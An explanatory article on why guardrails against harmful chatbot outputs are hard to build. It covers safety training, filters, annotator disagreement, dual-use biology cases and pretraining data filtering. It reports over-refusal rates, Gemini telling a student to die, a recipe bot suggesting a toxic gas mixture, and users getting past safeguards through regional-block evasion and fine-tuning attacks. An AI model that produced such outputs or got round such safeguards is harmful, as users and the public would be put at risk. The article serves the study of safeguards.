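# Why guardrails against harmful chatbot outputs are hard to build

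## What a chatbot guardrail is and where it acts

A guardrail is any measure, inside or around a chatbot's language model, meant to stop harmful answers from reaching the user. Harmful answers include working instructions for a weapon and encouragement to act on suicidal thoughts. Companies train their models to decline requests for such answers, put filters around the models and close the accounts of people who keep asking. None of these measures works every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped write, concluded that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes.

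Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs, outputs or both and determines whether and how to act on them. This definition covers filters but not training. The wider sense is more useful for building a complete system, because training and filters do overlapping work and a developer who strengthens one safeguard can sometimes relax another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in a 2025 report on safeguards that a model with better-trained behaviour may need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

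### From raw text to assistant

Developers train a general-purpose chatbot in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which they feed a very large and varied collection of text to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this through the whole collection, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

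These collections are too large for anyone to read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in many languages. The text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and material OpenAI crawled itself from research repositories, government sites, community sites and many other sources. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token, a rough figure for English, a person reading 250 words a minute day and night would need more than 50,000 years to read it all.

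At this stage, the model is trained only to predict text, and that goal doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. To predict the next word of a drug leaflet, a model has to learn patterns about doses, and many of the same patterns help it predict descriptions of poisoning in a toxicology report or a crime novel. All of these patterns are stored in one set of weights, with no separate part that a developer could remove. Yung-Chen Tang, in a 2025 explainer for the Technical University of Munich, describes the model as inheriting hate speech and misinformation along with useful knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can also develop a harmful ability by combining information from texts that are each harmless.

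Pretraining produces a base model, which is poor at conversation. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, the same prompt from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the text, which is all it was trained to do, while the post-trained version treats the prompt as a question.

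In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and teach it what to refuse. They usually start by training it to imitate written examples of good answers, including refusals. Then people, or other models using written principles, compare or grade the model's own answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This changes how the model usually uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as altering surface behaviour while leaving the underlying capabilities unchanged.

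The product people use includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some guardrails are built into the model and others into the system around it.

### Six places to act

A developer can act on the training text, post-training, the instructions included in every conversation, the user's message, the model's answer, and the user's account. The question "What is the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day?" shows how these differ. Most people who ask it have a fever or a bad back, but a few may be thinking of an overdose and could use the same words.

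The developer chooses the model's training data before anyone types the question. OpenAI's tools for keeping illegal material out of this data may include keyword rules, automatic classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. A developer could use similar tools to remove every passage about paracetamol overdose. But package leaflets, emergency-medicine textbooks and poison-control websites all contain such passages, and a model trained without them would give worse answers about overdose, where mistakes are dangerous. This is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum expects that removing all of it would severely degrade a model's usefulness in medicine and science, so this example assumes the passages stay in.

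Post-training then shapes how the model tends to respond. A flat refusal would fail the person with the bad back and might do little for the person at risk. A well-trained model might instead give the limit on the packet, add that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and explain what to do if someone has already taken too much. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on where and how Anthropic's models should respond when a conversation touches on self-harm. The aim was to avoid both blanket refusals and misread intentions. Training still leaves gaps. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests built to get round a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but other safeguards would still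 have to catch about one in twelve of these requests.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before each conversation. A pharmacy chain could use it to have the chatbot end every answer about doses with advice to ask the pharmacist. Operators can change it quickly because the model doesn't need retraining. Anthropic's system can also add instructions during a conversation to steer the model's reply if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware.

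A separate classifier, called a filter, can check the user's message before the model receives it and flag text that looks harmful. For the paracetamol question, the filter has only twelve words to judge by, and a badly tuned one might treat "the most" next to a drug's name as a sign of self-harm and block a question from someone with a headache.

A second filter can check the answer before the user sees it. This filter usually receives the question as well, which helps because the same classifier may pass a message as safe on its own but correctly flag it when given the reply too, as *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explains. Here the reply gives the packet limit and some sensible advice, so there is nothing to block. OpenAI uses the same two checkpoints on its image generator, where a monitor checks the text and images going in and then the finished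 image. It is harder to find out how well such filters work in practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed what providers document about their safeguards and found gaps here, including a classifier whose accuracy is unpublished and thresholds that remain proprietary.

Account measures depend on more than one message. A question about doses is more worrying after a week of messages about hopelessness than on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, and stricter rules for users the company believes are under 18. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts. These measures are sometimes applied by mistake. Anthropic counted about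 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and about 1,700 reversals, or roughly 3 percent. That figure is a weak guide to how many bans were mistaken, because the company judged the appeals itself and some wrongly banned users will never have appealed.

### Fixed replies and open requests

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary for a simpler chatbot. A pharmacy's website, for example, might use one that holds 200 replies about opening hours, prescriptions and common medicines, and picks whichever best fits the customer's message. Two pharmacists could read all 200 in an afternoon and remove any they dislike. The chatbot could then display only replies that a pharmacist has approved, though it may still pick the wrong one, such as the reply about adult doses when a customer asks about a child's.

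A general-purpose chatbot composes its answers token by token, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Even if only two continuations made sense at each step, an answer of 100 tokens could take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and real models choose from vocabularies of many thousands of tokens. Requests also vary widely. People ask about paracetamol in Swahili, in the middle of a short story, in a photograph of a label, or in the fortieth message of a conversation about something else. Checking a chatbot's answers in English doesn't establish that its answers in other languages are safe, because researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

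Some methods fall between these two. NeMo, a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia that Dong and colleagues examined, turns each incoming message into a list of numbers, finds the stored example requests whose numbers are closest, and follows a dialogue path that the operator has written for that kind of request. Anthropic, in its advice to businesses that build on its models, suggests restricting customers to a limited set of prompts, or the model to a fixed body of documents, to reduce misuse. Both methods make a chatbot safer by narrowing what it can do, which suits a pharmacy but not a company whose product is supposed to help with homework, contracts and software.

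Without a list of permitted answers, the developer has to describe what is permitted in a way that covers cases nobody foresaw. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of building guardrails to establishing these requirements, which vary by country and setting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report the same problem in training, where it remains hard to specify the desired behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across the range of real uses.

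### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

A guardrail can fail through over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request, or through harmful compliance, which means giving a harmful answer that the rule forbids. For a filter, over-refusal is a false positive and harmful compliance is a false negative. The invented counts below cover 1,000 requests to an imaginary chatbot.

| | Chatbot gives a full answer | Chatbot refuses, or a filter blocks |
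|---|---|---|
| **900 harmless requests** | 855 (correct) | 45 (over-refusal) |
| **100 harmful requests** | 10 (harmful compliance) | 90 (correct) |

The over-refusal rate is 45 out of 900, or 5 percent, and the harmful-compliance rate is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. Each rate uses the total of its own row as the denominator. A developer needs both rates because a chatbot that answered everything would be right 900 times out of 1,000 while complying with every harmful request. A chatbot that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request, but it would be useless.

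Adding layers lets fewer harmful requests through but stops more harmless ones. Suppose a message filter, the model's own training and an answer filter each miss 20 percent of harmful requests and wrongly stop 2 percent of harmless ones, all independently. A harmful request gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. A harmless request is stopped if any of the three blocks it, which happens 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or nearly 6 percent, of the time. Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. The calculation overstates the protection because real layers are not independent, and wording that gets past one may well get past the next. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several at once.

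An extra layer can block harmless messages along with harmful ones. In a small experiment, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev on prompts from XSTest, a test set that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. Jev blocked 181 of the harmful prompts and 24 of the harmless ones. Without the filter, the automatic count showed only three refusals of harmless prompts, and one of those was an error. The detector looked for typical refusal wording and had misclassified a good answer about pineapples joining political parties. Nearly all the over-refusal therefore came from the filter. Because the prompts are deliberately confusing, the figure of 24 is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

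A better model can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer legitimate ones. OpenAI ran its main tests of safe answering on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so those scores describe the model alone rather than the full system that ChatGPT users interact with.

Any such count also assumes that someone has already sorted the requests into the two rows. A request to plan a murder is easy to sort. The paracetamol question is harder, because it belongs in the top row for almost everyone who asks it, but the chatbot cannot tell who is asking.

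## Deciding which answers count as harmful

Before a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or build a filter to catch them, someone has to write down what counts as harmful. The larger companies publish long documents for this purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one of them, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Harm is difficult to define in writing because, as with the paracetamol question, it often depends on who is asking and what they do next.

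### A nurse, a nephew and a daughter

A hospice nurse might ask a chatbot what dose of morphine would be dangerous for a frail woman who weighs 45 kilograms, because a prescription looks too high and she has to decide whether to give it or call the doctor. A nephew who wants his aunt's money could type the same words. The table lists five rules a developer could write and the drawbacks of each.

| Rule | If the nurse asks | If the nephew asks |
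|---|---|---|
| Always answer | No cost | He gets a figure he can use against his aunt |
| Always refuse | She has to look elsewhere while her patient waits in pain | He has to look elsewhere too |
| Answer anyone who claims to be a nurse | She types one more sentence | He tells one lie |
| Describe the signs of an overdose and what to do, but give no figure | She learns what she already knows | He learns little that helps him |
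| Answer only users whose profession someone has checked | She has to register first, and gets nothing if her employer hasn't signed up | He gets no answer |

The fourth rule is a simple version of what developers call a safe completion. It suits a worried member of the public better than it suits the nurse. The fifth looks best only because the table leaves out the daughter who is caring for her dying mother at home and is afraid of giving her too much morphine. She would fail the check because she isn't a nurse.

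Choosing among these rules requires guessing how many of the people asking are nurses, nephews or daughters. If one asker in 10,000 were the nephew, refusing everyone would turn away 9,999 other people and only inconvenience him, since he could still find the figure in a drug reference. Refusing everyone is therefore a poor rule for morphine, but it might be a good one for a request where a single success could kill thousands of people and the answer is hard to find elsewhere.

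### Dual use and hidden intent

Many biology requests are of this more dangerous kind, and much of the knowledge involved is dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every request about growing pathogens or extracting venom toxins would also block this research. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know this and can present dangerous work as ordinary research. This is partly why it launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions.

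A month later, Anthropic published its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five real cases of biological research that people carried out with its models. All the users had bypassed the company's block on certain regions, and it banned their accounts. But the company could not establish that the research was illegitimate. The report describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

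One researcher used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable the immune system. It aimed to confirm that deleting one such gene weakens the virus in mice. Anthropic judged the knowledge equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one, and its filter let the request through. Another researcher built a catalogue of venom peptides, which are small proteins, to search for painkillers and antidepressants. The same catalogue could help someone design a paralysing agent.

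In several cases, information from outside the request raised suspicion. After the filter blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, staff investigated further, partly because the supposedly civilian work was to take place at a military research institute. Other signs are harder to interpret. The researchers concealed their location, but anyone in a blocked region has to do that to use Claude, even for homework. One asked Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports, which would fit either a weapons programme or a scientist guarding unpublished results.

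Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was less cautious. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He may be right, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic withheld the names of the laboratories, countries and agents. The company's own wider search gives some reason for doubt. It covered 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of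 them ordinary civilian science.

Intent can be just as hard to see in conversations that involve no science. The same report describes a studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. A rule against romance fraud would cover this scheme, but a filter applying that rule to single messages would miss it because each message would look like flirting.

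### How long a working rule becomes

A rule such as "do not help people commit crimes" is too vague for a filter to apply consistently, so developers divide harm into categories and subcategories. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a commercial system that reads about 12 billion tokens a day and sorts messages into 16 top-level, 64 second-level and 94 third-level categories. The upper two levels follow TC260, a Chinese standard for the safety of generative AI, and the company added the third for its own use.

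This list was still not detailed enough. With all the categories in its instructions, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, put only 46.7 percent of 1,500 test messages in exactly the right category. The company therefore drew more than 105,000 short case rules from about 300,000 labelled examples. A typical rule describes when it applies, the mistake models usually make in such cases and the correct decision. For each new message, a search program finds the ten rules that seem to fit best and adds them to the model's instructions. Accuracy rose to 82.1 percent.

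One test question was "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?", which a teacher could also set as an essay topic. Without the case rules, the model classified it as harmless. It counts as a risk under the company's policy, which covers rhetorical questions that cast doubt on whether a prohibited thing is bad.

The case rules also caused new mistakes. Someone wrote that they had cried with their head down on the desk and nobody had noticed. The search program found rules about mental-health emergencies, and the model treated ordinary sadness as a serious risk. The model also labelled a question about whether growing up poor affects dating as discrimination.

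The percentages imply that the model missed about 40 of the 934 risky messages without the extra rules and about 11 with them. It wrongly flagged about 36 of the 566 harmless messages without them and about 40 with them. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from naming the right category, which matters if a company wants to forward suicidal messages to a helpline but delete insults. Accuracy fell to 79.2 percent when the model got 30 rules per message instead of ten.

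### Countries, operators and ages

The drug question also shows that such a rule can depend on where it applies. In a country that is debating whether to legalise cannabis, a chatbot that treated the question as a violation would be refusing to discuss a current public debate. Dong and colleagues noted such differences between countries in 2024 and added that data privacy can matter less inside a company than in public. For example, a payroll assistant has to discuss employees' salaries with the payroll department, while a public chatbot should not discuss them with anyone.

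They also warned that requirements can conflict. In one of the September misuse cases, for example, researchers working on chikungunya reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations. Many businesses want that arrangement for good reasons, including medical and legal confidentiality, but it also prevents a developer from noticing a worrying pattern over several weeks. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data.

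Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the user's age. A very low-calorie diet plan may be reasonable for a 50-year-old whose doctor recommended one and dangerous for a 14-year-old with an eating disorder. A company that estimates its users' ages, as OpenAI does, will sometimes be wrong and apply adult rules to a child or children's rules to an adult.

### How often people disagree

Once the rule exists, people have to use it to label thousands of examples, because developers use the labels to train and test models. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same set of prompts and answers. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6 percent of the pairs, but mostly on ones that both considered harmless. The published figures imply that there were about 1,050 pairs. Both people marked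 93 of these as harmful, and only one of them marked another 78, so they agreed on little more than half of the pairs that either considered harmful.

Researchers correct for easy agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out as many "harmful" labels as before, but at random. For these two people, p<sub>o</sub> is 0.926 and p<sub>e</sub> is about 0.779, so κ is about 0.66. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

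People agree less on harder material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a κ of 0.55 for a deliberately difficult sample of prompts that a strong filter had misclassified, though people who disagreed usually differed by only one step on a four-step scale. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, found an average κ of 0.31 for chatbot answers, with 143 of 525 labels in dispute. When the four annotators rated the prompts, they put the categories of harm in almost the same order but disagreed about how severe the harms were, and their median scores ranged from 2 to 4.

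Even trained experts can disagree about which answers are harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide that they had calibrated beforehand. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on what they were rating, while the usual minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs a clear rule.

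In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person talking, and the third gave more weight to culture. If one rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists generally would disagree, and they scored the answers for quality as well as safety. But Jafari and colleagues found that the differences ran in consistent directions, so hiring more raters would not simply average them away.

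Other studies found better agreement with more specific rules. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians were generally consistent with one another when they judged simulated conversations using a guide written for suicide risk. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied one written safety policy, and their average κ was 0.786, using a version of κ for more than two people. But all three agreed on only 64 percent of the answers to one set of attack prompts.

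But high agreement doesn't make a rule right. Sun and Zhang report consistency above 95 percent for labels made under the policy that counts the drug question as a risk. Their annotators also started from labels suggested by a language model, which may have made their answers more alike.

### Finer rules or different rules

Writing a more precise rule can reduce disagreement, but how much it helps depends on why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some misunderstood and marked it unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Clearer instructions can fix this mistake, which is worth fixing because a harmful prompt can get a safe reply. In the study with the 161 and 103 harmful labels,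 labels for the prompt alone matched one annotator's labels for the whole exchange only 61 percent of the time, mostly because models had replied safely to malicious prompts.

Other raters had found a question the rule left open, such as whether a chatbot that changes the subject has done enough. A more specific rule can settle the question, but whoever writes it has to take a side. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it. Some disagreements appear to be about values from the start. In one case, college-educated raters as a group considered it unsafe to suggest tea for a cough, while those with a high-school education or less did not. Developers usually settle such cases by majority vote, which removes the minority's view from the training data.

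Asking annotators to record what the user seems to want can also help. *Paved with True Intents* measured the effect on a filter's F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Replacing old labels with new human ones raised the score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding notes on intent raised it to 0.822. These gains are small, and the notes describe apparent intent, which the nephew can fake.

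No list of rules can cover every case. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that clear rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to identify. It also warns that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, so it asks the models to use good judgement as well, which makes their behaviour somewhat less predictable.

A developer can instead use different rules in different places. A hospital's chatbot could answer the morphine question because only staff can log in, while a homework app for children could decline it. Anthropic gives verified life-science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. Some filters make it easy to change the rules. Dong and colleagues describe Llama Guard, a filter from Meta that accepts categories written by the operator, and *CourtGuard* presents a filter that can switch to a new written policy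 without retraining. Dong and colleagues caution that the result depends on how well the model understands the new categories, so each operator would still need to test its own version.

Rules of this kind depend on accurate information about who is using the chatbot. One reseller in the September report gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude, so checking the account holder would have revealed nothing about most of the users. Operators can also be the problem, as the dating-app studio was. A general-purpose chatbot open to everyone often has no hospital login or school register to rely on, so the daughter with the morphine in her kitchen is subject to whatever rule the developer has written for strangers.

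## Dealing with harmful material learned from broad text

A written rule describes the answers a chatbot should give, but the underlying model has learned from trillions of tokens of text written without that rule in mind. The model sometimes reproduces or recombines this material in a conversation where it does not belong, which is called out-of-context recall. For example, a death threat that would be ordinary dialogue in a thriller might appear in a reply to someone who wants help with homework.

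### Copying, misapplied patterns and inference

The simplest case is verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a training passage word for word. A model may learn to continue a passage exactly if the passage appears many times in its pretraining data. This is harmful when the passage contains somebody's home address, though it is useful for a famous poem. A developer who knows which passage to look for can at least find it in the training data and delete it.

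A model can also apply a familiar pattern to the wrong content, and then there may be no harmful passage in the training text to delete. In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched *Savey Meal-bot*, a recipe tool to help customers use up leftovers. Pekic reported in *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste* that it ran on ChatGPT technology and needed at least three ingredients. Customers soon typed in things that weren't food. According to the NZ Herald, the political commentator Liam Hehir entered water and two cleaning products and received a recipe for an "aromatic water mix". The mixture would have given off a deadly gas. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine* lists other suggestions, including "poison bread sandwiches" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes.

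The bot probably didn't copy these recipes. Nearly every recipe on the web turns its listed ingredients into a dish with an appetising name, and the bot did the same with a list that included poison. Deleting every mention of toxic gas from the training text would not have fixed this. It might have made things worse by removing safety warnings, which can teach a model that cleaning products are dangerous. A check that each ingredient was a food would have been more useful. The supermarket promised to keep fine-tuning the tool and retired it in March 2025, after about 88,300 recipes.

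It is harder to explain why, in November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan that he was "a burden on society" and asked him to die. He was using it for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults, CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. In Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'*, a Google spokesperson said that language models "can sometimes respond with nonsensical responses" and that this was an example. The spokesperson also said that the reply broke Google's policies and that the company had taken action.

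This explanation doesn't identify a cause, and "nonsensical" is an odd word for a grammatical message addressed to its reader. One hypothesis is out-of-context recall. The web contains plenty of abuse and stories about machines turning on people, and a long discussion of old age might have made a phrase about burdens on society more probable. Nobody outside Google can test this, because it would require searching Gemini's training text for similar passages and examining how the model produced the reply.

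Models can also infer facts that no single training document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because it uses information from training that does not appear in the context, which is the text of the current conversation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a smaller set of texts describing a fictional German-speaking chatbot called Pangolin. When the researchers later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

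*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could combine clues from many documents. Researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them with memorised figures. None of the statements identified City 50337, but the fine-tuned model could name it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food with accuracy well above that expected from guessing. The original model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead, so the inference probably took place during training.

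This matters for guardrails because a developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave the evidence for it in ordinary laboratory protocols. But GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it in the experiment, which is easier than working out a dangerous method that nobody has described. The results were also unreliable, and in another task the model failed to learn some simple mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that newer models may infer more.

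### Filtering the training text

The earliest remedy is to remove harmful text before pretraining. A program scores every document for harmfulness, the developer chooses a threshold, and the model trains only on the documents below it. Correcting a poorly chosen threshold may mean training the model again.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove training documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list specialist terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training text for those terms with a simple program. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and needed no further check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest to pick out those that were really about the unwanted subject, since a document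 that mentions pathogens may only be advice about washing salad. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they hid the list of options and measured the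 probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned their own models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out of the pretraining data. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added later. They caution that 10,000 steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the dataset and questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

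Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They describe this as a one-third reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing. That is fair, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose.

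Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier that scores well in tests can still make a poor filter. They had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless examples and tested six kinds of classifier on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harm, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used the small model to flag documents and Claude to check them. This combined filter slightly increased dangerous knowledge, while the small model worked better alone. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents on which Claude had scored so well.

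### Sparing the useful neighbours

Lowering a filter's threshold removes more dangerous text, but also more of the useful text beside it. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

Part of the problem is that filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article about growing lettuce indoors may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the tokens related to the unwanted topic. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" could refer to biology or computing. They then either ignored the flagged tokens when adjusting the model's weights or replaced them with a placeholder.

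Rathi and Radford's models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so medicine stood in for the knowledge to remove and biology for the knowledge to keep. With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents reduced its performance only to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Models filtered either way scored near chance on medical licensing questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on more distant subjects.

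Filtered models still answered medical questions, though often with nonsense. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another sensibly said that dry lips can be a symptom of various conditions, but listed cancer first. A chatbot that answered the paracetamol question this way could be more dangerous than one trained on published overdose reports. A developer who removes a subject from the training data therefore also has to train the model to decline questions about it.

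Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. The model that had seen placeholders in place of the filtered tokens learned to refuse these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss one and refuse the other.

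Medicine may also be an easier test than weapons-related biology, because it is a large field with its own vocabulary, whereas the dangerous parts of virology are scattered through a subject that the developer wants to keep. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that dual-use information is hard to filter well. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the missing text restored.

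Even text that looks worthless may have some value. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when developers have plenty of computing power but a limited supply of text, using no filter can produce the best language model. The filters were meant to remove low-quality text, so the finding is about what a model can lose when data is discarded and doesn't give developers a reason to keep weapon instructions.

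### What filtering cannot prevent

Filtering training text seems to be better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues trained models on text with the toxic material removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. They suspect that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. A model may also need to have seen abuse to recognise it. If so, removing cruel passages would be a poor way to prevent another reply like Gemini's.

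Filtering training data also doesn't control what users or search tools later add to the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This weakens the case for filtering in chatbots with web access. However, someone who can find the right paper could often read it without a chatbot, so the model may add little. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this property by connecting the filtered model to a restricted database only when a trusted user logs in.

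Some unwanted text will get through any filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, still picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them. When they deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for this in larger models but reduced performance generally. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter.

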